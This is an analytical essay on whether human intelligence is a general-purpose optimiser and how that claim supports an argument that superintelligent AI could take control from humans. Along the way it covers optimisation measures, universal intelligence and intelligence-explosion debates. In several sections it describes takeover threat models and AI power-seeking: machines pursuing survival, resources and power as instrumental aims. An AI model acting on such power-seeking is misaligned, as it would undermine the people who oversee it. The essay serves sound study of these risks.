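# Is human intelligence a general-purpose optimiser? The claim and its use in arguments about superintelligence

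## What the claim says and where it enters the argument about superintelligence

One influential view holds that human intelligence is a general-purpose optimiser: a capacity to steer the world towards many kinds of goal in many domains, including domains that natural selection never shaped it for. Nobody's distant ancestors needed to calculate orbits or price insurance, yet people now do both. The view matters well beyond psychology because it supports a well-known argument about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The argument has five steps:

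1. Humans are general-purpose optimisers.
2. This capacity gave humans control over other species.
3. Machines can have the same capacity, and more of it.
4. Machines with much more of it would stand to humans as humans now stand to other animals.
5. Unless the goals of those machines suit humans, humans lose.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the worry in step 4 the gorilla problem, because the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide.

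People who think that human intelligence is specialised deny step 1. They say that humans are good at a limited family of problems and mistake that family for the whole. If they are right, step 3 is also doubtful, because it is no longer clear what single capacity a machine would have more of. People who trace human power to culture deny step 2. They can grant that individual humans are clever and still hold that human power comes mostly from knowledge passed down and improved over generations. Others deny step 1 for a different reason. They accept that humans are versatile but deny that they are optimisers, because people mostly satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. Someone who accepts all of the argument's claims about humans can still reject step 4, if the comparison between species does not carry over to machines that humans build and run.

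Step 5 also requires that power be useful for almost any goal. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, identifies this as the usual root of the concern, since agents with very different aims will all find power useful and so will pursue it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that staying in existence, acquiring resources, gathering information and becoming smarter all increase an agent's power. The argument therefore works even if the machines hate no one, as long as their goals differ from ours and humans control things they could use.

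The claims about humans serve here as evidence, not strictly as premises, because a machine could optimise powerfully across many domains even if no human ever had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose vocabulary much of this debate uses, makes the case for danger without mentioning human nature. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Optimization* that an AI with a strong ability to steer the future can do a great deal of harm or good, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, while one with only a weak ability can do little of either. The human case adds a precedent. If people are general-purpose optimisers, such optimisers can exist, and if that is how people came to dominate other animals, history contains one example of what happens when one appears. The rival views would remove this precedent and leave only the possibility that a machine could be such an optimiser.

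### Optimisation power in bits

An optimisation process reliably produces outcomes that rank high in some preference order, out of many possible outcomes. Yudkowsky's example of such an outcome is a Toyota Corolla. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms would make a vehicle, and most of those would be worse than the Corolla. The Corolla is not optimal, since better cars exist, but its designers still had to find an arrangement within that tiny fraction that was better than most of the others.

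Yudkowsky measures the smallness of the target. Rank all the possible outcomes by the preference order, count those at least as good as the one achieved, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Minus the base-2 logarithm of that share is the optimisation power in bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

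Suppose a market manager can lay out the stalls in 1,024 ways and chooses the 4th best. Four layouts are at least as good, counting the chosen one, so the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2 to the power of 8, the manager has exerted 8 bits of optimisation. Choosing the best layout would have counted as 10 bits, and choosing the 512th best as only 1. Each extra bit halves the share, so 20 bits corresponds to roughly one outcome in a million.

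The number depends heavily on which layouts are listed and how they are ranked. If someone adds 64,512 layouts that block the exits, all of them worse than the original 1,024, the same choice is now 4th out of 65,536 and worth 14 bits, though the manager has done nothing different. If someone instead keeps the original list but reverses the preference order, as a rival trader might, the chosen layout comes 1,021st and is worth about 0.004 bits.

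*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) deals with part of this by replacing the count with the probability that a result this good would have occurred if the agent had done nothing, or had taken some standard action. Absurd layouts that would never have come about then add almost nothing to the score. But somebody still has to say what would have happened by default, and that is most of the difficulty with a question like "how much have humans optimised the Earth?" Another problem raised in the post is that a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Second best out of three earns the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. One attempted repair uses utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is, measured upwards from the worst outcome. It fails because anyone can lower the score as far as they like by adding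 an imaginary catastrophe to the list, even one with zero probability.

An observer also has to know what the preference order is. The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky that, without some restriction on the preferences one may assume, any behaviour counts as optimising something. Whatever string thirty coin flips produce, one could posit a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's answer, which *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives at more length, is that an observer must use some of the evidence to infer what the system wants and how powerful it is, and the resulting description must then predict or compress the remaining evidence better than a description without goals would. Chess passes this test easily. Someone facing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could predict that the machine would win without being able to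 predict its moves. Whether ordinary human conduct passes as easily is much less clear.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for the vast majority of real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal for cruder methods to approximate. This seems a fair assessment, since the measure gives a definite meaning to "this agent optimised more than that one" once the task, the possible outcomes and the preferences are fixed, but does not give a single figure for how much a species optimises.

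It also doesn't settle who deserves the credit. One commenter on *Optimization* observed that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but perhaps only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and said this was one reason he speaks of optimisation processes and not just of optimisers. This leaves a gap in the five-step argument, because even if humanity as a whole has exerted an enormous number of bits of optimisation on the planet, it would not follow that the general-purpose optimiser is an individual human mind.

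### Why "efficient" and why "cross-domain"

Yudkowsky does not equate intelligence with optimisation power. He defines it as efficient cross-domain optimisation, and both adjectives are there to exclude something.

The definition includes the word "efficient" because brute force can also optimise. A program that tries all 1,024 market layouts will find the best one and score the full 10 bits without any cleverness. Similarly, natural selection has produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build, but it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conjectures that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would far outdo biology. He wants a definition on which the engineers count as more intelligent, so he suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

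Hanson thought the division made little sense, and proposed that Yudkowsky use a production function from economics, which describes output on a particular task as a function of the inputs. Yudkowsky partly agreed. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetical operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind may well be better designed, because the rarity of the result grows exponentially with the number of bits. He admitted that the division was "handwaving", a way of saying that resources matter, and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering of minds instead of a score.

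A commenter raised a related difficulty by comparing two tasks. The first is to output 10 million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output 10 million digits that play as a pleasant song. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though this task is hard and a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees the short program at once, but it would be the harder one for a searcher that tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passes. He is right, so bits measure how rare a success is but are a poor guide to how difficult it was for the particular mind that achieved it.

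"Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as Deep Blue, which exerted great optimisation power over chess positions and none over anything else. In real conflicts nobody enforces the rules of the game, so Yudkowsky wants a definition that gives credit for creative shortcuts, such as plucking the opponent's queen off the board. The argument about superintelligence depends on this part of the definition. People use traps, fences and poisoned bait to beat stronger animals by moving the contest into a domain where the animals cannot compete.

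The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses the phrase as its working definition of intelligence. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* admits that the definition is imprecise and suggests tightening it by fixing standard distributions of preferences and environments, both weighted towards what people care about. "General" would then mean general relative to those weights, with ability at science counting for more than ability at abstract painting, and success in the solar system for more than success inside a black hole.

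### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to do the weighting without human preferences comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed expert definitions and distilled them into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

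Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything observed, received and done so far and gives the next action (or the odds of each action).
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A simple one tosses two coins and pays a dollar when the agent has guessed the number of heads. The goal is part of the environment, since the environment determines what earns reward.
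- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
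- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The sum has to cover many environments because no single one is enough to measure intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves this for environments without chance, where an agent that ignores everything it observes can match another agent's reward by replaying the other agent's moves. Since there are infinitely many environments, the weights cannot all be equal. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, a person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, and no intelligence test would accept 58, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

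Suppose there are only two environments, one with K = 3 and so a weight of 1/8, the other with K = 5 and so a weight of 1/32. Performance in the first then counts four times as much as performance in the second.

| Agent | Reward where K = 3 | Reward where K = 5 | Plain average | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1125 + 0.0031 ≈ 0.116 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0625 + 0.0281 ≈ 0.091 |

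B performs more evenly and has the higher average, and most people would call it the more general agent, but it ranks lower. With these rewards, A ranks higher whenever the second environment is more than one bit more complex than the first, and the two tie at exactly one bit. Legg and Hutter note that short programs contribute by far the most to the sum. An agent that does very well in simple environments and badly in complex ones can therefore outrank an agent with the opposite profile, even though much of what humans find impressive in one another happens in complex environments.

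The weights depend on the reference machine. If the two complexities in the toy case are swapped, B wins by 0.128 to 0.041. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change the order of agents, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. Hibbard (2008) argued that the formula is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted. The strongest result is in Leike and Hutter (2015), *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which showed that for any computable behaviour there is a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. The construction puts heavy weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from the favoured behaviour. An agent that presses the same button for ever can score near the top in this way, and AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest possible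 score under the original machine, can score near the bottom. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Nobody would choose such a contrived machine, but we lack a principled rule for excluding contrived machines, and Leike and Hutter see no prospect of one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step in the argument. It welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights. Legg and Hutter's answer to critics who cite the no free lunch theorem also depends on the choice of weights. According to the theorem, all non-repeating search methods do equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem, and Legg and Hutter reply that their average is not uniform.

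Under the formula, Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine gets little reward in the rest. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation scores higher. Legg and Hutter decline to guess how humans would score. They write that people should do well in very simple environments, but that much of the brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses, and some machine learning algorithms might turn out to have comparable scores. Nobody can calculate the human score exactly, because no program can compute K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test, and note that this is not straightforward because a computer can only approach the quantity in the limit. As it stands, then, the most general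 formal definition of intelligence available does not support the claim that humans are especially general.

Legg and Hutter also disagree with Yudkowsky about efficiency. They regard a resource limit in the definition of intelligence as "superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. An agent that looked up ready-made answers in an impossibly large table would get the top score under their definition and a low one under Yudkowsky's. The argument about superintelligence involves both performance, which determines what a machine could do to humans, and efficiency, which determines how soon anyone could afford to build it.

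### Three senses of "general"

Much of the disagreement about whether humans are general comes from using one word for three properties.

Present competence is what a system can do now. Capacity to learn is what it could come to do after experience or instruction. A newborn child has almost no competence but a great capacity to learn. Legg and Hutter rely on this difference when they contrast Kasparov with Deep Blue. If the rules of chess changed, they argue, Kasparov would remain a formidable player, while the computer would be useless until its engineers intervened. Computational universality is a third property, the ability to carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. A patient person with a rulebook, a pencil and endless paper has it, and so does a forty-year-old home computer with endless storage.

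Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine could qualify through present competence alone, with a separate ready-made skill for each domain and no ability to acquire another. Universal intelligence combines competence with learning, because an agent's total reward includes what it collects while still learning. When people say that intelligence gave humans control over other species, they must mostly mean learning, since nobody is born knowing how to build a trap. Computational universality gives little support to any step of the argument. It ignores time, so a system could be universal and still take a million years to work out where a herd will be, which is too slow to help a hunter. It also does not come in degrees, so if human generality consisted in universality, a machine could match it but not exceed it, and step 3 would fail.

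## The case that human intelligence is general-purpose optimisation

Defenders of this view accept that humans cannot solve every problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky credits people with "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, which allows for intelligence well above the human level. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom attributes human dominance to abilities that other animals' brains lack. The fullest recent statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. Its first chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power". The case rests mainly on the breadth of what people do, the small biological distance between people and chimpanzees, and the ordinary practice of calling one creature smarter than another.

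### Intelligence as prediction and steering

The 2025 book divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, and steering is another word for optimisation. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, compares the word "intelligence" to the word "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn another form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that does the work of intelligence counts as intelligent, however it works inside. The stock market predicts share prices across many companies far better than any individual can, and the chess program Stockfish steers a board towards checkmate better than any person, yet neither resembles a brain.

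Predictions can be scored objectively. If a forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely is paid in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened, she does better by exaggerating. An honest report earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a claim of certainty earns 0.70. Scoring her by the logarithm of that probability makes honesty her best strategy. In base 2, an honest report averages −0.88, a report of 90% averages −1.10, and a claim of certainty brings an infinite penalty if it stays dry. The logarithm also gives the same total whether she treats rain and wind as one combined question or as two, and according to the supplement no other rule that rewards honesty does. Since there is only one world to check forecasts against, minds that get better at predicting come to agree.

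Agents that are skilled at steering need not agree in this way, because they can have different goals. Two equally good generals, for example, can want opposite outcomes. The supplement supports this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which it summarises roughly as follows: anything that pursues some outcomes over others either does so inefficiently or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. Evidence can correct the beliefs, but the utility function can be almost anything. So more training can make a machine's predictions more accurate without making its goals any better for humans. Step 5 of the superintelligence argument relies on this possibility.

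The supplement adds that a very good predictor must also steer, since it has to plan experiments and change course when they go wrong. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical piece in Reason magazine, replies that this shows only that a system unable to run experiments will miss some predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would forecast better but still couldn't control the weather. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers power from prediction alone, but it doesn't weaken the human precedent, because people both predict and steer.

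The definition also doesn't require breadth. Stockfish and the stock market both satisfy it, each within one narrow domain. Yudkowsky's older phrase, "efficient cross-domain optimisation", included breadth, whereas the newer account needs a separate argument that humans can optimise across many domains.

### The argument from breadth

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, also from the book's supplement, argues that human success comes from versatility and not from special instincts. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea, but humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in metal vessels they designed. Our foraging ancestors never went to the deep ocean, so natural selection cannot have fitted their brains to that problem in particular. Their descendants solved it anyway, along with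 calculus and computer programming. According to this argument, human brains must therefore contain something that works well outside the conditions that shaped it, and the simplest candidate is an ability to solve problems in general.

Yudkowsky illustrates the same point with a dam. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he answers an AI researcher who holds that all intelligence is specialised by observing that people can function on the Moon and an octopus cannot. People manage there because the Moon is like the Earth in basic ways. Past experience still predicts the future, and electrons keep the charge they had yesterday. Humans would fail too in a universe without such regularities, so he claims that human intelligence is general only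 across the kinds of problem our world contains. He gives the same answer to the no free lunch theorem.

Defenders infer that a broad intelligence is a powerful one, because a versatile mind can choose what kind of fight to have. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on MIRI's site, contrasts the teeth, claws, armour and venom of other animals with the unimpressive grey lump in a human skull.

The breadth of human ability is also used to argue that intelligence can exceed the human level, because people are bad at many of the things they can do. Yudkowsky finds it extraordinary that people play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers, and program computers with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If a brain can do this much with abilities that evolved for other purposes, a machine that could redesign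 itself for each task should be able to do more.

One could answer that people have already crossed the only threshold that matters. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* imagines a "General Intelligence Theorem", which says that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, so other minds could be faster but not deeper. The theorem's obvious inspiration is computational universality. Yudkowsky replies that some people will never understand linear algebra. Such a person could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse would be universal in this sense too. He grants that every future technology we can now imagine seems to be within human understanding, but he doesn't count this as strong evidence. He is right not to, since people could hardly list the technologies they can't conceive of.

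Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, accepts that general intelligence is possible and worth worrying about, but denies that humans have much of it. He argues that people can solve many problems presented in a form that suits human learning, but would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a random complicated Turing machine (an abstract computer that follows a fixed table of rules). He expects them to score very low on a universal measure of intelligence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected in the comments that nothing with limited computing power could predict random Turing machines. He also pointed out that people became chemical engineers and programmers before any species had evolved to specialise in such work. Armstrong answered that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, and that human society took a long time to reach its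 present power by building on its past.

Dai has the stronger argument in the exchange about Turing machines, because a test that everything fails cannot show that humans in particular are narrow. Armstrong's answer still limits what we can conclude from the breadth of human abilities. The submarine and the Moon landing show that humans are much more versatile than other animals, but that is compatible with modest generality and a great deal of accumulated help.

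### The small distance from chimpanzees

The second argument concerns how hard it is to increase intelligence. Yudkowsky sets it out at length, and in outline it goes:

1. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same gross anatomy.
2. Natural selection, which works without foresight, produced the difference in roughly five million years.
3. Later improvements did not take drastically longer than earlier ones. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not need ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
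4. Large gains in ability therefore did not require exponentially more effort or exponentially larger brains.
5. A machine that used each gain to make the next one would climb the same slope at increasing speed.

The last step is the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky describes it with a quantity k borrowed from nuclear physics, where k is the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Here, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, each gain is half the previous one, and the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth gain is over a hundred times the first. Human inventors have not been able to use their inventions to enlarge their own brains, so he thinks the steady growth of human economies is a poor guide to what a self-improving machine would do.

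His most interesting evidence for step 4 is that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking had nearly stopped being useful, or extra neurons had nearly stopped adding to it, selection would favour using less energy, and brains would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, even though Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms. Better algorithms must therefore have made a larger brain more useful. He admits that we can infer little about amounts from this, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that selection has not strongly favoured size alone in very recent times.

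Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably became far more intense, which could explain why the gains came quickly, but he argues that the returns on each improvement still cannot have fallen very far. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the size of the population. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If each improvement had helped much less than the one before, evolution would have stalled. He acknowledges a gap in this argument, which is that an improvement's effect on fitness may not match its effect on ability. If hominids competed for the cleverest mates, someone only slightly cleverer could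 have had many more children.

The sample might also mislead us, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Carl Shulman and Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012. In Yudkowsky's summary, very improbable steps should appear spread about evenly through the history of any planet that passes them all. The period from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too small a part of the Earth's history to be a likely place for such a step, though one may have occurred earlier.

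A species that learns to share knowledge through speech and writing crosses a threshold that brings a large benefit, but it can cross it only once. If most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees came from such thresholds, a machine with a better brain might gain much less over humans than humans gained over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky takes this possibility more seriously for communication than for generality. He replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have passed every important threshold, and he names some that humans clearly have not passed, such as the ability to expand onto new hardware or to rewrite one's own code. His reply is a good reason not to assume a ceiling, but it doesn't establish how large the next gain would be.

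In a 2018 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans by arguing that selection in the line that led to chimpanzees mainly favoured success at being a chimpanzee, which only partly overlaps with the ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology may therefore have gone unused for millions of years. When these abilities became advantageous among human ancestors, selection improved them quickly. On this account, the jump came from a change in what selection favoured, and the earlier lack of technology is not evidence that technological ability was hard to produce. Richard Ngo, who named this the changing selection pressures argument in 2020, quotes Christiano's reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

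*Changing selection pressures argument*, a wiki entry on the dispute, states that AI developers will always be optimising for something like scientific ability, so no similar change of target lies ahead and progress should be continuous. Christiano's reply undermines the inference from the speed of human evolution to a sudden leap in AI, because people who want useful machines should collect the easy gains as they go. It does not restore a ceiling at the human level, and it even relies on the idea that simple changes can bring large gains.

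People disagree about whether AI developers would find all the simple changes that could greatly improve their systems. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thinks such changes to chimps probably existed, since humans did evolve, and sees the real question as whether AI developers would miss similar ones. If developers could overlook one for years, a leap in AI abilities remains possible, but the chimpanzee example doesn't establish how likely that is. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, discusses a related argument. Evolution produced human learners who gained abilities much faster than evolution could add them, but Pope rejects the inference that AI training will also produce an inner learner that gains abilities faster than the training can add them.

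### The argument from fuzzy concepts

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, answers the objection that there is no such quantity as intelligence by arguing that it can be as real as strength, which is also a fuzzy concept. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is a useful summary of many claims about lifting, boxing and grip because these abilities tend to go together. The summary breaks down in close cases. Tyson might outbox Arnold Schwarzenegger but lift less, in which case there may be no answer to who is stronger. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but nobody can say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

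For the comparison to hold, intellectual abilities must be correlated too. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. He sees the same pattern across species and machines, since humans would beat chimpanzees on both halves of the test and the language model GPT-4 beats its predecessor GPT-2 on both. A machine could therefore surpass people in enough ways to be fairly called "smarter than human" even if people remained better at some things, just as humans are smarter than chimpanzees without being better at everything.

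Alexander uses the argument to show that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, but he says it does not show that one will happen. In his analogy, a box of steroids has a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger still. Humans have done something similar with intelligence, by inventing writing and later by adding iodine to the diet.

The analogy works best when the difference in ability is large. Abilities correlate among people partly for reasons that Alexander lists, such as health, schooling and age, which need not apply to a machine. Armstrong objects that the correlation need not exist for AIs. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, predicts that AI will combine superhuman abilities with subhuman ones, sometimes within a single domain. Even in sport, the correlations weaken among top athletes. Commenters on Armstrong's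 post agreed that a very heavy person would lose to a lighter one at most sports, but noted that Olympic athletes in different events have very different bodies.

Alexander's argument gives Bostrom's definition a clear meaning, since a machine that beat people in virtually every domain would be smarter than they are in any sensible sense of the word. The argument gives less reason to expect that a machine's abilities will improve together, because that depends on how general intelligence works internally.

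### One compact method or an ensemble

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that a single efficient method works across most domains that matter in the real world, so an improvement made in one domain carries over to the others. The ensemble hypothesis is that no method works across these domains, or that every method that does is hopelessly inefficient, so a general intelligence has to combine many narrow optimisers, some of them built as needed.

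The post places humans nearer to an ensemble of specialised systems than to a general-purpose optimiser. Damage to one part of the brain can leave a person unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. People who practise chess or the piano seem to develop dedicated circuits for those skills. But in people born blind, the visual cortex takes over other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that at least some of the underlying machinery is flexible. Most of the evidence for specialisation also comes from perception, which evolution has refined for far longer than abstract reasoning. The post's guess is that a more general layer handles planning and learning new tasks.

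A commenter proposed a third kind of mind, one that needs special-purpose processes but can generate them for almost any task. This seems the best description of how people learn a trade, and the poster replied that it was mostly what the ensemble hypothesis had meant. On this account, better general machinery would let a mind learn new subjects faster without making it more accurate in all the subjects it already knew. Defenders of human generality can accept this. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described general intelligence as a "complex supersystem of interdependent internally specialized processes". *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* takes the opposite extreme and treats general intelligence as a property that a system either has or lacks.

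If intelligence is an ensemble, the superintelligence argument gives much less reason to expect rapid progress. A machine could not become better at everything by improving one central method. Somebody, perhaps the machine itself, would have to make progress in each domain separately. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* argues that in activities like selling insurance, each further gain in predictive accuracy is worth much less than the last, so going far beyond human ability might not repay the cost. The post acknowledges that this reasoning fails in contests where the winner takes most of the prize. Another commenter asked why an AI could not learn all the domains in parallel. It could if computing power were cheap enough, so the obstacle would be the cost of computing, which tends to fall.

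The link between generality and power also weakens. In Armstrong's toy model, a mind has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. Suppose the same effort could build any of the first three minds below.

| Mind | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
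| Social specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists joined badly | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |

Multiplication favours balanced abilities, but the specialist still scores higher. Combining it with an equally unbalanced spatial specialist produces a mind weaker than either alone, because the two interfere with each other. The numbers are invented, so they show only that this is possible. But in such a world, the first dangerous machine might be excellent at manipulation with only the bare minimum of general understanding, and it would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Dai added that a purely narrow tool becomes this kind of mind as soon as a human uses it, since the human supplies the general understanding.

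The human precedent still holds. If human brains are ensembles, and human intelligence still gave people control over other species, then that control never depended on a compact method. Step 3 of the argument would have to describe a machine with better specialised abilities and better ways of building and combining them, rather than one with more of a single capacity. Such a machine could still far surpass people, but an advance in one domain would no longer be a reason to expect advances in the rest.

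## The case that human intelligence is specialised, and the no free lunch theorem

Two AI researchers, François Chollet and Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general at all. Chollet created Keras, a programming library for machine learning, and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. They accept that people can do far more than other animals. But they think people are good only at the problems evolution prepared them for and at similar ones, and can't solve a much larger number of problems, most of which go unnoticed. If they are right, step 1 of the superintelligence argument is false.

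Chollet made the case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI quotes passage by passage. Chollet argued that a mathematical result, the no free lunch theorem, rules out general intelligence. He also argued from experience that every intelligent system we know is specialised. A Go program is specialised in Go, an octopus in being an octopus and a human in being human. He imagined putting a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain comes prepared for hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes set in a moving head. He concluded that improving the brain alone could not raise intelligence without limit, just as speeding up one conveyor belt cannot keep raising a factory's output.

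### Intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives a more careful version. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how far the tasks differ from those it has already met. A prior is what a learner assumes about a problem before seeing any data from it. If two people start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for ten hours each, the one who ends up playing better is by this definition more intelligent, at least over games of that kind.

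Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence because a program given enough examples can become skilled at one task without being able to learn others. For example, a program could store a huge table of game situations with a good move for each, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar entry. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but it would be useless at the next game until somebody filled another table. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

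A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a machine whose designers built in its skill at chess. In Chollet's formal scheme, an intelligent system writes a program for a task during training. The tester then freezes the program and runs it on new situations, without help from the system that wrote it. Intelligence in this scheme lies in writing the program, so the intelligence behind Deep Blue's chess belongs to IBM's engineers.

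Since the definition always refers to a range of tasks, generality is a matter of degree. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, and bodies that evolved for the African savanna can climb Everest and swim the Channel. But the fittest person alive would die at once on Venus or in interstellar space, and such places make up almost the whole universe. He thinks human minds are likewise surprisingly adaptable but still highly specialised. Yudkowsky uses much the same facts to argue that humans are general. He compares people with other animals, whereas Chollet measures them against every task a mind could conceivably face.

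Chollet's best evidence comes from route-finding. Given a map with a small number of towns, people quickly find a round trip that is close to the shortest possible. Asked for the longest round trip, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited town. The map is the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from the people. Chollet attributes it to people solving such puzzles by eye, with brain machinery that evolved for getting around on the ground. People are also excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively helpless in four dimensions.

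These results show that unaided people have strong, specific biases. They are weaker evidence of what people can learn to do, since anyone who hears the farthest-town rule can follow it, and anyone with a pencil can multiply the ten-digit numbers that Chollet says human memory cannot hold. He acknowledges in a footnote that groups and external tools make people more general, but calls the gain incremental.

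He thinks priors help people as well as limit them, since people learn some things remarkably fast because they start with good assumptions. He rejects the idea that the mind is a blank slate and the idea that it is a bundle of fixed programs. He also sees no reason to think that human efficiency is the highest possible, so a machine could learn more efficiently than people do, or over a wider range of tasks. Step 3 of the superintelligence argument can therefore hold even if his objection to step 1 is correct.

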